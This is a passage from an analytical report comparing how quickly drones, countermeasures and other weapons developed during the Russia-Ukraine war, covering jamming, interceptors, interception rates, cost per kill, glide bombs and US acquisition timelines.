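His explanation fits the pattern of damage, but a lost drone coming down at random would leave much the same pattern. Human pilots are another possibility. Six weeks earlier, *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) had attributed Russia's precise strikes on Kyiv to cameras and mesh networks, in which drones relay one another's signals back to an operator. However, Beskrestnov says that jamming over the city now blocks radio-controlled drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. If the jamming works as well as he says, human pilots are a less likely explanation. Code from one of the December drones, examined by someone outside Ukraine's government, would be far better evidence than either argument.

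Zelensky warned at the United Nations in the autumn of 2026 that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years. A developer told Euromaidan Press that both sides already had the capability and would probably use it more over the next 18 months. Cheap computers and capable autonomous flight already exist, so these dates are believable for armies that will accept many attacks on the wrong object. An army that wants drones to choose targets about as well as a good pilot may have to wait longer, because target recognition has improved less convincingly than flight.

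## Do defences against drones improve as fast?

Much of the constant revision of drones in Ukraine responds to countermeasures, which keep changing too. The usual measure of this contest is the adaptation cycle, the time between one side's new measure and the other side's working answer to it. The length of that cycle depends heavily on what counts as "working". An engineer may get a fix flying on one drone within days, but it makes little difference to the war until thousands of crews have it.

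### Jamming and new frequencies

FPV drones began attacking in early 2023. Most used radio links designed for hobbyists, which were easy to jam. RUSI, the London defence institute, found that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front and that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses "at 10,000 a month"*. That total includes all types of drone and all causes of loss.

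Ukraine's most successful answer was new firmware, the software that runs a drone's components. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Halferty Hardy and Remler, 2026) describes two packages that spread in spring 2024, MILELRS for the radio receiver and MILBETA for the flight controller. The packages encrypt the pilot's commands, change frequency and let the drone use several receivers at once. Crews could load them onto the cheap civilian parts they already had, so no new factories were needed. Even so, the firmware did not spread until about a year after FPV attacks began.

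Russia then switched to jamming the video link, using powerful transmitters that overwhelm the pilot's receiver. Ukrainian crews moved the video to much higher frequencies, where it is hard to distinguish from satellite signals, and flew relay drones that keep the receiver away from the jammer. By 2026 these measures had only partly solved the problem.

Russia had a countermeasure to control-link jamming even earlier, but was slow to buy it. In 2023 a small Russian laboratory developed an encrypted radio link called Kuznechik ("grasshopper"), but its developer says military procurement officials derided it. The army kept using poorly configured civilian radios, which Ukrainian jammers could trick into disarming the drones.

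Changing frequency is a simpler way to avoid a jammer. In mid-2024, near Pokrovsk, Russia brought in hundreds of drone operators using a frequency that Ukrainian jammers did not cover, according to a soldier's account in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026). Several villages fell before the Ukrainians adapted. Defenders can build jammers that cover more frequencies, but spreading the same power over a band ten times as wide leaves only a tenth as much at each frequency. Jammers also disrupt friendly drones. Ukrainian soldiers told Schwennesen and colleagues that they sometimes switched their jammers off so that neighbouring units could fly drones, leaving themselves exposed. Some units now prefer to intercept the video from enemy drones.

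Jamming still works well enough to be worth using. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite a tally by a soldier who fought for Ukraine, in which 43% of FPV missions hit something and 31% failed because of jamming. If every jammed drone had hit, the hit rate would have been 74%. This is one soldier's count, and its 43% hit rate is well above the 10–20% that CSIS's interviewees gave for ordinary pilots, but it shows how much more often drones might hit if nobody could jam them.

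### Fibre-optic cable and terminal guidance

Russia was the first to use fibre-optic FPV drones, according to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025), a paper from Carleton University in Canada. The drones appeared in early 2024 and made it much harder for Ukraine to protect its supply routes near the front. Ukraine copied the design, which let it strike back in the same way but did nothing to stop the Russian drones.

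A fibre-optic drone is immune to jamming and, because it emits no radio signal, harder to find. Defenders have to stop it physically, with a net, a gun or another drone, or attack its crew. Terminal guidance also defeats jamming, but only over the last part of the flight. Camouflage and decoys can still confuse the software, but neither side seems to have a general defence against terminal guidance.

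### Interceptor drones

An interceptor drone is a fast, cheap drone that destroys another drone in flight, usually by ramming it or exploding beside it. A radar or other sensor finds the target, and a pilot steers the interceptor by camera. In 2024 Ukrainian units started using ordinary FPV drones this way against Russian reconnaissance aircraft. According to Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general writing for the Lowy Institute, they then built up dedicated teams, partly to deal with fibre-optic drones, using interceptors that cost much less than their targets.

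Ryan says Russia adapted very quickly. Its crews studied the interception videos that Ukrainians posted online, flew higher and repainted their drones to make them harder to spot. New equipment took longer. The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) reports that Russia had been adding jammers and machine-vision cameras to some drones since late 2024. By September 2025, Russia had recently begun mass-producing Supercam reconnaissance drones that detect an approaching interceptor's radio signals and dodge automatically. The first devices came perhaps six months after the interceptors, and mass production began about a year after them.

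Russia responded to interceptors that hunt Shaheds mainly by making its drones faster. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* traces the history of the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed. A jet-powered model from Iran first appeared over Ukraine in January 2024. Russia's own jet version, the Geran-3, reached about 480 km/h, twice the speed of the propeller model, but its old airframe could not withstand sharp turns at that speed. Russia had to redesign the airframe and reorganise its production lines, and the resulting Geran-4 and Geran-5 appeared in 2026. By the last full week of November 2026, almost three years after the first jet model appeared, jets made up nearly 60% of the attack drones and decoys Russia launched, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026).

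### The Rubicon Centre

Killing or driving off a drone crew stops all their future flights, while destroying a drone removes only one cheap weapon. Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, set up the Rubicon Centre in August 2024 to combine drone development, training and combat in one organisation. Its detachments get equipment directly from manufacturers and report back on how it performs. They hunt drone crews up to about 40 kilometres behind the front, along with the radars, jammers, radios and supply vehicles those crews depend on. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans think electronic reconnaissance is probably essential to finding hidden crews, whose powerful antennas reveal their positions.

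The attacks reinforce one another because, with fewer radars and jammers near the front, more Russian drones survive to search for crews. Watling (2025) explains in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that the aim is to shorten Ukrainian pilots' reach by pushing them back. A drone with a 15-kilometre range can strike 12 kilometres past the front if its crew is 3 kilometres behind it, but only 7 kilometres past it if the crew has to retreat to 8 kilometres behind.

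Rubicon's first big success came about six months after its founding, in Russia's Kursk region, part of which Ukraine had seized. Analyst Rob Lee told RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, that Rubicon's attacks on supply routes were a key reason Russia retook nearly all of that territory in February and March 2025. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans also repeat a claim that Rubicon destroyed 70% of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade. That brigade may well have been among the worst hit, so the figure is weak evidence of average losses.

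Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* reports that by late 2025 people in Kyiv and at the front were concluding that Ukraine had in effect lost its lead in drones. Ukraine hunts Russian drone pilots too, and gives its units extra points for hitting them, but it has not found a way to stop Russia's Rubicon centre. Rubicon's own growth may be weakening it more than Ukraine's efforts are. *Inside Rubicon* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), reports that the centre grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, lowering its standards and taking drone teams from ordinary units. Russia has still not achieved a breakthrough with it.

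### Does the cycle really last weeks?

People often say that each side in Ukraine now answers the other within weeks. Electronic-warfare specialists made an early version of this claim at an American conference around the end of 2023, telling Breaking Defense that drone technology needed upgrading about every eight weeks. In September 2025 The Strategist wrote that new technologies lasted about seven months in 2022, five or six in 2023, three or four in 2024 and barely four to six weeks by early 2025. The article links to sources for many of its other claims but not for these figures. The figures also measure how long a technology stays in service before it is replaced, which could be shorter than an adaptation cycle if engineers simply improve their own designs.

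The founder of TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian FPV maker, says that Ukrainian companies revise their products every week. He was responding to the head of the German arms company Rheinmetall, who had compared Ukraine's drone industry to playing with Lego, so he had good reason to choose a striking number. Schwennesen and colleagues quote him but put the average revision cycle at six months. Their only source for that average is the director of a company that makes sea and underwater drones, which probably take longer to change than FPV drones.

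Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) estimates that Russian changes "consistently" follow Ukrainian innovations by three to six months. That seems reasonable for many copied designs, and FPRI's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) also reports that Ukraine usually innovates first while Russia copies and scales up. But the pattern isn't fully consistent, since Russia was first with fibre-optic drones.

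The actual steps give a slower picture than most of these claims. The dates below are approximate, especially for first use.

| New measure | Working answer | Adaptation cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming of FPV control links, 2023 | New Ukrainian firmware, spring 2024 | About a year |
| New Ukrainian firmware, spring 2024 | Russian video jamming | Unclear, probably weeks or months |
| Russian video jamming, 2024 | Higher frequencies and relay drones, partly effective | Still open after about two years |
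| Fibre-optic drones, early 2024 | Interceptor teams, partly effective by 2025 | A year or more |
| Terminal guidance, 2024 | No general answer | Still open |
| Interceptors against reconnaissance drones, 2024 | Evasion devices, late 2024 to September 2025 | Six months to a year |
| Interceptors against Shaheds, 2025 | Jet drones in large numbers, 2026 | About a year |
| Rubicon's attacks on crews, early 2025 | No general answer | Still open after more than 18 months |

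Much of the disagreement comes from treating software and hardware updates alike. A crew can install new firmware in an afternoon, and a team that has already found the fault may release a fix within days. This fits the British timetable of new code every few days and new hardware about every six months. New hardware requires design, parts orders, production, delivery and sometimes paperwork. A Ukrainian charity that invented a mobile drone-repair workshop told The Strategist that certifying it took nine months, although the charity had written the criteria itself.

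Among hardware contests, the one over the Geran's satellite-navigation antenna has the best-documented dates. The antenna combines signals from several elements to cancel interference from particular directions. Four elements can cancel three jammers, and eight can cancel seven. The first Shaheds had four elements in 2022, and so did the Russian replacement in mid-2023. An eight-element circular version was in use by January 2025, a 16-element one by March, another layout about three months later and a Russian 16-element model by the end of the year. CSIS concludes that Russia adapts at a pace measured "in weeks rather than years". That is fair for early 2025, when one version followed another in about eight weeks, but the previous step had taken around 18 months.

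The Geran's modem shows how long an experiment can take to become a standard part. In November 2023 a Geran turned up with a 4G modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin. By June 2025 almost all Gerans had a standard version. The first modem was a quick improvisation, but most of the fleet did without one for another year and a half, so dating the change from the first drone makes it look faster than it was.

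### How many drones get through

Interception rates show whether these revisions help drones reach their targets. Most of the figures below originate with Ukraine's armed forces, which count a drone as stopped if it was shot down, or if it crashed or disappeared after jamming. They come from CSIS's *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos* and its history of the Geran, Kossov's *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026), and Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026). The overall rate for November comes from h.ua.

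| Period | Share stopped | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 – October 2024 | 84% | Missiles and drones together |
| February 2024 | 77% | Geran drones |
| May 2024 | 97% | Geran drones |
| December 2025 | 80% | Russian air attacks |
| March 2026 | 90% | Russian air attacks |
| 22–28 November 2026 | 83% | All long-range drones and decoys |
| 22–28 November 2026 | 91% | The same, without jets |
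| 22–28 November 2026 | 77% | Jet-powered drones only |

Russia may have partly caused the May 2024 peak itself by fitting the Geran with a new antenna that made the drone easier to stop. An apparently Russian technical report blamed the eight-element antenna, which was just two four-element units placed side by side, but CSIS is not certain that the Geran carried it.

The fall from 90% to 83% during 2026 seems to come mainly from the jets. Ukraine still stopped 91% of the other drones in late November, but 255 jets got past its defences, compared with about 70 other drones. Jets made up nearly 60% of launches and almost 80% of the drones that got through. Their share of the long-range drones Ukraine brought down rose from 38% in October, according to counts in Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026), to about 55%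 in that November week.

Ukraine's defences against jet-powered drones have not clearly improved since the autumn. On 30 September the air force reported stopping a record 84% of them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026), though that figure includes jammed drones and may describe a single day. In early December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the interception rate at about 80% and called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation", according to Fenbert's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026).

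Decoys make the defence look better than it is, because stopping an unarmed drone counts as much as stopping an armed one. For December 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* puts the hit rate at 17% of all drones launched, which agrees well with the 80% interception rate for that month. Excluding decoys, the hit rate was 28%. The two hit rates imply that nearly four in ten of the drones were decoys.

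Even if defenders intercept the same share of weapons, bigger attacks do more damage. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* found that Russia's largest combined attacks grew from about 100 weapons early in the war to nearly 300 by 2025. If defenders stop 84% of the weapons, 16 get through in an attack of 100 and 48 in an attack of 300.

Ukraine has a harder time striking Russia. RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025) reports that when Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended target, about 10 (7–10%) arrive, and their small warheads often do damage that Russia can quickly repair. Across all targets, fewer than 10% of Ukraine's long-range weapons arrived. These figures come from Ukrainian officers and armed-forces data, and are probably not exaggerated, since they are unflattering to Ukraine. At $20,000 to $80,000 a drone, each arrival at a defended target costs between about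 $200,000 and $1.2 million. Ukraine gets better results by attacking oil refineries and other flammable sites that Russia has left undefended.

RUSI found that Russian air defences gradually got better at shooting down GMLRS, the American-made guided rockets that Ukraine first used in 2022. The share of rockets that hit fell from close to 70% that year to around 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8% in 2025. On average, the share roughly halved each year, a large improvement that took years rather than weeks.

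### Guns, nets, lasers and the cost of a kill

Guns are cheap to fire, and Ukraine has many mobile teams that shoot at Shaheds from trucks, but jet-powered drones fly fast and high enough to make this much harder. Nets work against small drones whatever frequency they use. In 2024 Ukrainian gun crews protected their artillery between missions by hiding it in shelters under several layers of netting, but they still had to move it out to fire. Lasers need only electricity for each shot, but they have to hold the beam on one spot long enough to burn through, and fog or smoke weakens it. Ukraine's defence ministry did not mention lasers among the means it used to stop more than 8,000 missiles and drones in October 2026.

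Missiles can stop almost any drone, but often at a price the defender cannot keep paying. The basic calculation is:

cost per drone destroyed = interceptor price ÷ chance of a kill

A Shahed-type drone costs Russia roughly $35,000 to $60,000, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone Revolution Is Forcing Europe to Rethink the Economics of War*. This comparison uses $45,000. Ukrainian interceptor drones typically cost a few thousand dollars, taken here as $3,000. RUSI notes that a missile able to stop a ballistic missile can cost as much as a hundred Shaheds, which is $4.5 million at $45,000 each. The kill probabilities below are assumptions.

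| Interceptor | Price | Chance of a kill | Cost per drone destroyed | Compared with a $45,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone | $3,000 | 50% | $6,000 | 13% of its price |
| The same drone against a faster target | $3,000 | 10% | $30,000 | 67% of its price |
| Top air-defence missile | $4.5 million | 90% | $5 million | 111 times its price |

The interceptor drone costs less per kill than the Shahed it destroys if its chance of a kill is at least 7%. The missile would cost a hundred times as much as the Shahed even if it never missed. This comparison leaves out radars, crews and the value of what the Shahed might have destroyed, and a cheap decoy would narrow or erase the interceptor drone's advantage. Spending $5 million to shoot down a Shahed is worthwhile if it saves a power station, provided the defender has enough missiles. Ukraine doesn't seem to have many to spare,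 since it stopped only 8% of Russia's ballistic and hypersonic missiles that autumn, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

The middle row helps explain why Russia built jet-powered drones. A faster drone can lower an interceptor's chance of a kill and so make a cheap defence expensive. But Kaushal and Cranny-Evans observe that Russia's one-way attack drones became steadily more expensive as it tried to overcome guns, jamming and interceptors. Cheap defences have therefore raised Russia's costs even where the interception rate has not risen.

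### Replacing a lost advantage

Most of the visible changes to Russia's long-range drones have served to keep up with Ukraine's defences. Ukraine stopped 84% of missiles and drones in the first two years of data and 83% of long-range drones in late November 2026. In between, Russia repeatedly changed the antenna, added modems and cameras, doubled the top speed and redesigned the airframe. Jamming still stopped nearly half the Geran drones in some night attacks in early 2026, even though their antennas had four times as many elements as before. Russia would probably be much worse off without these changes, but they have not produced a lasting rise in the share of drones that get through.

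Russia's net gain came mainly from building more drones. If Ukraine stopped 84% of the 13,300 air attacks in 2024 and 80% of the 56,700 in 2025, the number getting through rose from about 2,100 to 11,300. If the interception rate had stayed at 84%, about 9,100 would still have got through in 2025. On these rough figures, the larger number of attacks accounts for three-quarters of the increase.

The evidence on short-range drones is thinner. Ukraine's defence ministry says its forces neutralised more than 43,000 Russian tactical drones in October 2026, but nobody can calculate an interception rate without knowing how many Russia launched. New frequencies and firmware mostly restored links that jamming had broken. Fibre-optic cable and terminal guidance look more like gains, because they made jamming, the cheapest and most widespread defence, much less useful, and nothing equally cheap has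 replaced it. Defences have roughly kept pace with long-range drones, at least in the share they stop, but they have probably fallen behind at the front.

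## How quickly do other weapons develop?

Most weapons take far longer than a small drone to reach troops. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's costliest weapons every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) estimates that 104 of these programmes will cost more than $2.4 trillion in total, and reports that delivering a first usable capability now takes over 12 years on average. Ukrainian volunteers and workshops needed about a year at most to turn racing drones into FPV weapons. This gap is weak evidence that drones are special, because anyone would expect a $400 drone to take less time than a nuclear submarine.

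### What the 12-year average counts

GAO measures the time from a programme's formal start to its "initial operational capability", the point at which some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. This excludes earlier research and the years it may take to equip the rest of the force.

The 12-year figure seems to describe mainly unfinished weapons. Seventeen large programmes have not reached initial capability but have a published date for it, and those dates imply an average of 149 months, or 12.4 years. The 43 programmes that have reached it took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. The average for all 60 is about 11.4 years.

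Another 15 large programmes have no date or a classified one. Some are so delayed that officials are still working out a new date, and leaving them out probably makes the average look better than it should. The average also leaves out cancelled weapons. The Army gave up on the M-10 Booker, a light tank, after more than seven years, and the Navy cut its Constellation frigate from 20 ships to two after more than five.

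The average can include only the 75 "major" programmes. A programme generally qualifies as major only if it costs more than $1 billion to develop or $4.5 billion to buy. The average therefore describes large American projects rather than weapons in general, and excludes cheap weapons that small companies develop in a year.

The Pentagon also has a faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition", which should take no more than five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, which for most weapons means nobody had yet shown a prototype working in realistic conditions. Eight of those programmes are still on the route, and seven still have immature technology. One of the worst results was the Army's augmented-reality headset. After seven years, nearly 10,000 headsets are going into storage because soldiers found them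 hard to wear and no better than their existing equipment.

Some programmes moved quickly. The F-15EX fighter reached full-rate production within five years, but it is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972. The Army's Mid-Range Capability, a ground launcher for two existing Navy missiles, reached troops in September 2023, about three years after the Army chose the design. Both programmes mostly combined parts that already worked, as the first builders of FPV drones did.

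### A fighter, two missiles and a radar

The United States chose Lockheed Martin to build the F-35 fighter in October 2001, and the Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready in July 2015, nearly 14 years later. Development continued after that, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the original programme ended only in March 2024, more than a decade late and $250 billion over plan. Upgrades are slow too. From July 2023 to July 2024, the Pentagon refused to accept new F-35s because the software for their upgraded computers was not ready.

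The Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon, also called Dark Eagle, flies at more than five times the speed of sound. The Army began the programme in 2019 and expected to field the first battery, including its missiles, no earlier than early 2026, more than two years late. Problems in early flight tests had stopped missile production until a full test succeeded in late 2024. GAO expects the second battery in early 2027, although Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* gives fiscal year 2028. The programme completed one software delivery in fiscal 2025 and hopes to make two a year from 2027. By comparison, under the rough British timetable for drones, new code arrives every few days.

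The Air Force is developing a smaller hypersonic missile for its F-15s. To try to protect the schedule, it cut the planned flight tests from seven to five, and officials told GAO there was "effectively zero margin left". The schedule may hold if every test goes well, but with fewer tests the Air Force would learn less about the missile before buying more.

Sentinel, the replacement for the Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missile, is slower still. Development began in September 2020, the Air Force reported a serious cost overrun in January 2024, and it now hopes to field the missile in the early 2030s. Only 4 of its 15 critical technologies are mature, and about 18% of its code is complete. The missile should first fly in 2027, from a pad above ground, but its first launch from a silo is not due until 2030. Ballistic missiles can be developed faster. The Air Force took the original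 Minuteman from approval in 1958 to the first missiles on alert in October 1962.

Air defence falls somewhere in between. In October 2019 the Army chose Raytheon to build a new radar for its Patriot batteries. Production began in April 2025, and the Army expects initial capability in the summer of 2027, nearly eight years after it chose Raytheon. But soldiers in Guam are already using two of the radars and suggesting changes, so the time to first use by troops was closer to six years.

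GAO's dates for past events are reliable because its auditors check programme documents and interview officials. Its dates for future events come from programme offices that have missed earlier deadlines, so they are best read as the earliest likely dates.

### Russian glide bombs

Russia's glide bombs are probably the best test of whether drones are the only weapons changing quickly in this war. A glide bomb has folding wings and satellite guidance, so a jet can drop it from high altitude and turn away while the bomb glides towards a fixed target. Russia began the war with huge stocks of ordinary bombs, but Ukrainian air defences made it too dangerous to fly over targets and drop them.

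Russia responded with the UMPK, a wing kit that ground crews attach to an old bomb. The dates below come mostly from photographs and wreckage described in *Russia deploys new, longer-range bombs in war against Ukraine* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2025).

| First reported | Version | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | UMPK kit on a 500 kg bomb | 60–70 km |
| Spring 2024 | UMPB D-30SN, designed as a glide bomb | Up to 90 km |
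| August 2024 | UMPK with longer wings | About 95 km |
| July 2025 | UMPB-5 | Over 100 km |
| October 2025 | UMPB-5R, with a jet engine | 130 km in one attack, up to 200 km claimed |

Four new versions in 33 months is about one every eight months, not much slower than the roughly six months for new drone hardware in the British timetable. The first kit reached the front less than a year after the invasion began.

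How quickly the range improved depends on whether versions with engines are included. The Aviationist (2026) puts the range of the newest UMPK kit at 95 to 100 km without an engine, if the aircraft drops it from an altitude of 12 km at about 1,000 km/h. The range was 60–70 km in January 2023, so it has grown by about 12% a year, the same rate as for the Mavic quadcopter. Ukrainian military intelligence reported a test of 193 km in the autumn of 2025, apparently with an engine, which would be an increase of nearly 50% a year. RBC-Ukraine quotes Serhii Beskrestnov as saying that the UMPB-5 can glide 150 km without an engine and that there was "nothing technologically new" in it. The engine in the UMPB-5R is a commercial Chinese model, and Russia uses another Chinese engine in its jet-powered Geran-3 drone.

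Longer range makes glide bombs less accurate when their satellite signal is jammed. In good conditions, half of them land within 8 to 15 metres of the target, according to Zanier and Anderson (2026) in *Countering Russia's Glide Bomb Warfare in Ukraine*. But jamming can block the signal, and the bomb then estimates its position from its own motion sensors, with an error that grows throughout the flight.

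Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine learned how to jam Russian bombs* (2025) describes the extended-range bombs as Russia's answer to Ukrainian jammers and says they fly twice as far as before. Other sources give the first kit a range of 60–70 km, which would make the increase closer to 50%. Photographs of the longer wings date from August 2024, so jamming may be only one reason for them, and staying further away from Ukrainian air defences would have been a sufficient reason by itself.

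A UMPK glide-bomb kit costs about $20,000, the price of 50 or more ordinary FPV drones. But the bomb carries 150 to 200 kg of explosive, while an FPV drone carries a few kilograms at most. This comparison leaves out the fighter-bomber, which costs tens of millions of dollars and which Ukraine sometimes shoots down.

Russia's use of glide bombs has grown more slowly than FPV production. It dropped more than 40,000 in 2024, or about 109 a day, and nearly 44,000 in the first 11 months of 2025, or about 130 a day. Most were still older types, and according to Militarnyi's *Defense Intelligence*, Russia planned to make only about 500 of the new long-range bombs by the end of 2025. Even so, Zanier and Anderson, both air force officers at a NATO-linked centre, argue that glide bombs have affected the battlefield more than almost any other Russian weapon.

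### Artillery and missiles

Kaushal and Cranny-Evans argue that drones are only one part of a larger change in how Russia attacks. In 2022, Russian gunners relied on volume of fire. A journalist saw 480 rockets land on a single position. Some Ukrainian soldiers recalled that nearly three hours could pass between a Russian drone spotting them and the first shells landing. In 2015, Russian forces had been able to shell targets within minutes of spotting them, but in a much smaller area.

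Russia already had a precise shell, the Soviet-era, laser-guided Krasnopol. A drone or a soldier points a laser at the target, and the shell steers towards the reflected light. It reaches only 25 km and works poorly under low cloud. By 2023 Ukraine's Western guns and rockets had driven Russian artillery too far back to hit them with the Krasnopol, so Russia increasingly used Lancet drones instead. A pro-Russian website recorded 777 Lancet strikes in 2023 and just over 1,800 in 2024.

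By 2024 Russian crews were using these weapons in sequence against Ukrainian guns. Ordinary shelling pinned down a gun, and then crews launched Lancets one after another until one hit. If they all failed, a larger drone guided in an improved Krasnopol shell. The shell had changed modestly, and much of the improvement came from having more drones to find targets. It is hard to say whether this counts as progress in artillery or in drones.

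Drones do not seem to have replaced many shells. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans compared weekly Lancet strikes with Russian shelling in three sectors and found that shelling tended to be somewhat lighter in weeks with more Lancet strikes (correlations of about −0.3). They found no statistically significant evidence that the strikes came before the drop in shelling. At one point in 2024, Russia was still firing about 45,000 rounds a day, with help from North Korean supplies.

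Russia has changed the organisation of its long-range campaign as well as the technology. In late 2022 it put its air operations under more unified command and concentrated on the Ukrainian power grid. Planners then learned to send drones after missiles, perhaps to hit the same targets again before repairs were finished. By one count, an average of 3.6 drone strikes followed each missile strike in an area in 2024, and seven in 2026. But pauses of four to eight days still separate the waves of attacks, so Russia seems to be planning bigger attacks, but no faster.

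Ukraine has developed some missiles almost as quickly as drones. Engineers spent most of the 2010s developing the Neptune, the anti-ship missile that sank the Russian cruiser Moskva in April 2022. A version for land targets was in use by 2023, and in March 2025 Zelensky announced a successful test of a version with a range of 1,000 km, compared with about 300 km for the original. If the announced range is right, it grew by almost 50% a year over three years of war.

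Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that makes the FP-2 drone, says its Flamingo cruise missile went from idea to successful tests in about nine months. It says the missile can carry more than a tonne of explosive up to 3,000 km and costs roughly $500,000. Reusing an old jet-trainer engine saved much of the usual development work. These figures come from a manufacturer looking for orders, and passing tests is much easier than reliably getting through air defences.

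Ukraine's ballistic missile has taken much longer. Work on it started and stopped repeatedly from the 2000s, and Zelensky announced a successful test only in August 2024. The war seems to have sped up Ukrainian missile development in general, but developers can reuse more technology from existing machines in a cruise missile, which is essentially a small jet aircraft, than in a ballistic missile.

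### Satellites, cyber operations and targeting software

Software can change faster than any drone airframe. SpaceX began launching its operational Starlink satellites in 2019, so the network was already working when Ukraine publicly asked for it on 26 February 2022. The first terminals arrived two days later. That spring, Dave Tremper, the Pentagon's director of electronic warfare, said that SpaceX had defeated an attempt to jam Starlink by changing a line of code the day after reports of the jamming appeared. That is far faster than any recorded adaptation of drone hardware. Starlink's hardware changes more slowly, with a new generation of satellites every couple of years.

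Military satellite programmes are generally slower. Breaking Defense notes that all 13 Space Force programmes in GAO's review had schedule setbacks in 2025. Software can be revised quickly, but programmes that are mostly software can still be slow. In April 2026, according to GAO, the Space Force cancelled one such programme, a ground system for controlling GPS satellites, after 13 years and more than $7 billion.

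Cyber operations may have the shortest cycles of all. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, measures how long attackers take to exploit a software flaw after the maker releases a fix. The average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023, or by more than 40% a year. Most of these attackers were criminals or spies rather than soldiers, so the figure is only a rough guide to military operations. Still, Microsoft counted eight families of destructive software that Russia used against Ukraine in the first months of the full-scale war.

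Getting into a well-defended network can take much longer than writing the code to attack it. In December 2023, Russian hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, for several days. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the company's systems since at least May. An attacker may also be able to use a given weakness only once, because the victim will then fix it, whereas a factory can ship thousands of drones of the same model.

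AI for finding targets and planning attacks also reached troops quickly. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone video, and American forces were using its software against Islamic State by that December. In 2024 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 soldiers using a later version could match the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's military, said in 2023 that an Israeli system had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, compared with the 50 a year that analysts used to produce.

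Output rose roughly a hundredfold in the American case and more than 700-fold in the Israeli one, which would imply faster progress than any drone has made. But neither figure measures how many of the targets were correct, and people with less time to check each one may approve more mistakes. Commercial developers now release new AI models every few months, so armies can improve this software without developing the underlying models. Targeting software is therefore a strong candidate, along with drones, for the fastest-moving military technology, though nobody outside the armies that use it can measure its accuracy over time.

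### Large uncrewed aircraft and submarines

Most large American drones develop slowly, which suggests that removing the pilot is not enough to make a weapon develop quickly. In August 2018, Boeing won the contract for the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker that will operate from aircraft carriers and refuel Navy jets. Boeing's own demonstrator flew in 2019, but the first aircraft built for the programme did not fly until April 2026. The date for initial capability has slipped by two and a half years, and development testing should continue into early 2028. GAO's figures imply a total cost of about $16.5 billion for the 76 planned aircraft, or nearly $220 million each, including development.

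The MQ-4C Triton, a large Navy surveillance drone, took about 15 years from its start in 2008 to initial capability in 2023. Since then its makers have delivered more than 20 software updates, roughly one every seven weeks. A very slow programme can therefore revise its software fairly often once the aircraft is in service, though the Triton's next major upgrade is not due until March 2029.

At sea, the Navy began work in 2017 on the Orca, an uncrewed submarine about the size of a railway carriage, to meet what it called an emerging need for laying mines. It received the first prototype eight years later, in September 2025. By contrast, Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with explosive sea drones eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion. The Orca is far harder to build because it has to travel long distances underwater, but its development was slow even though it carries no crew.

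The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones that will carry missiles and fly alongside crewed fighters, are a partial exception. The Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the first models in April 2024, and both had flown by the end of October 2025. It wants them in service before the end of the decade, at perhaps $25 million to $30 million each. If it meets that goal, they will have taken about half as long as the average major programme, but still several times as long as an FPV drone. The MQ-25 is also uncrewed, so much of the gain over it may come from different contracts and simpler requirements.

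### A flying bomb and the guns against it, 1944

Fast cycles of measure and countermeasure are much older than small drones. Germany approved development of the V-1 flying bomb in June 1942 and first fired it at London in June 1944. The V-1 was in effect a jet-powered one-way attack drone, which a simple autopilot steered towards a city. It took two years to field, much less time than most of the weapons in GAO's review.

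Britain developed a working defense against the V-1 within about eleven weeks. In mid-July commanders moved the anti-aircraft guns to the coast, where they had a clear field of fire. New American radars aimed the guns automatically, and small radio fuses detonated the shells close to the target. In the first week after the move, the guns shot down 17% of the V-1s that entered their zone. By the last week of August they were shooting down 74%.

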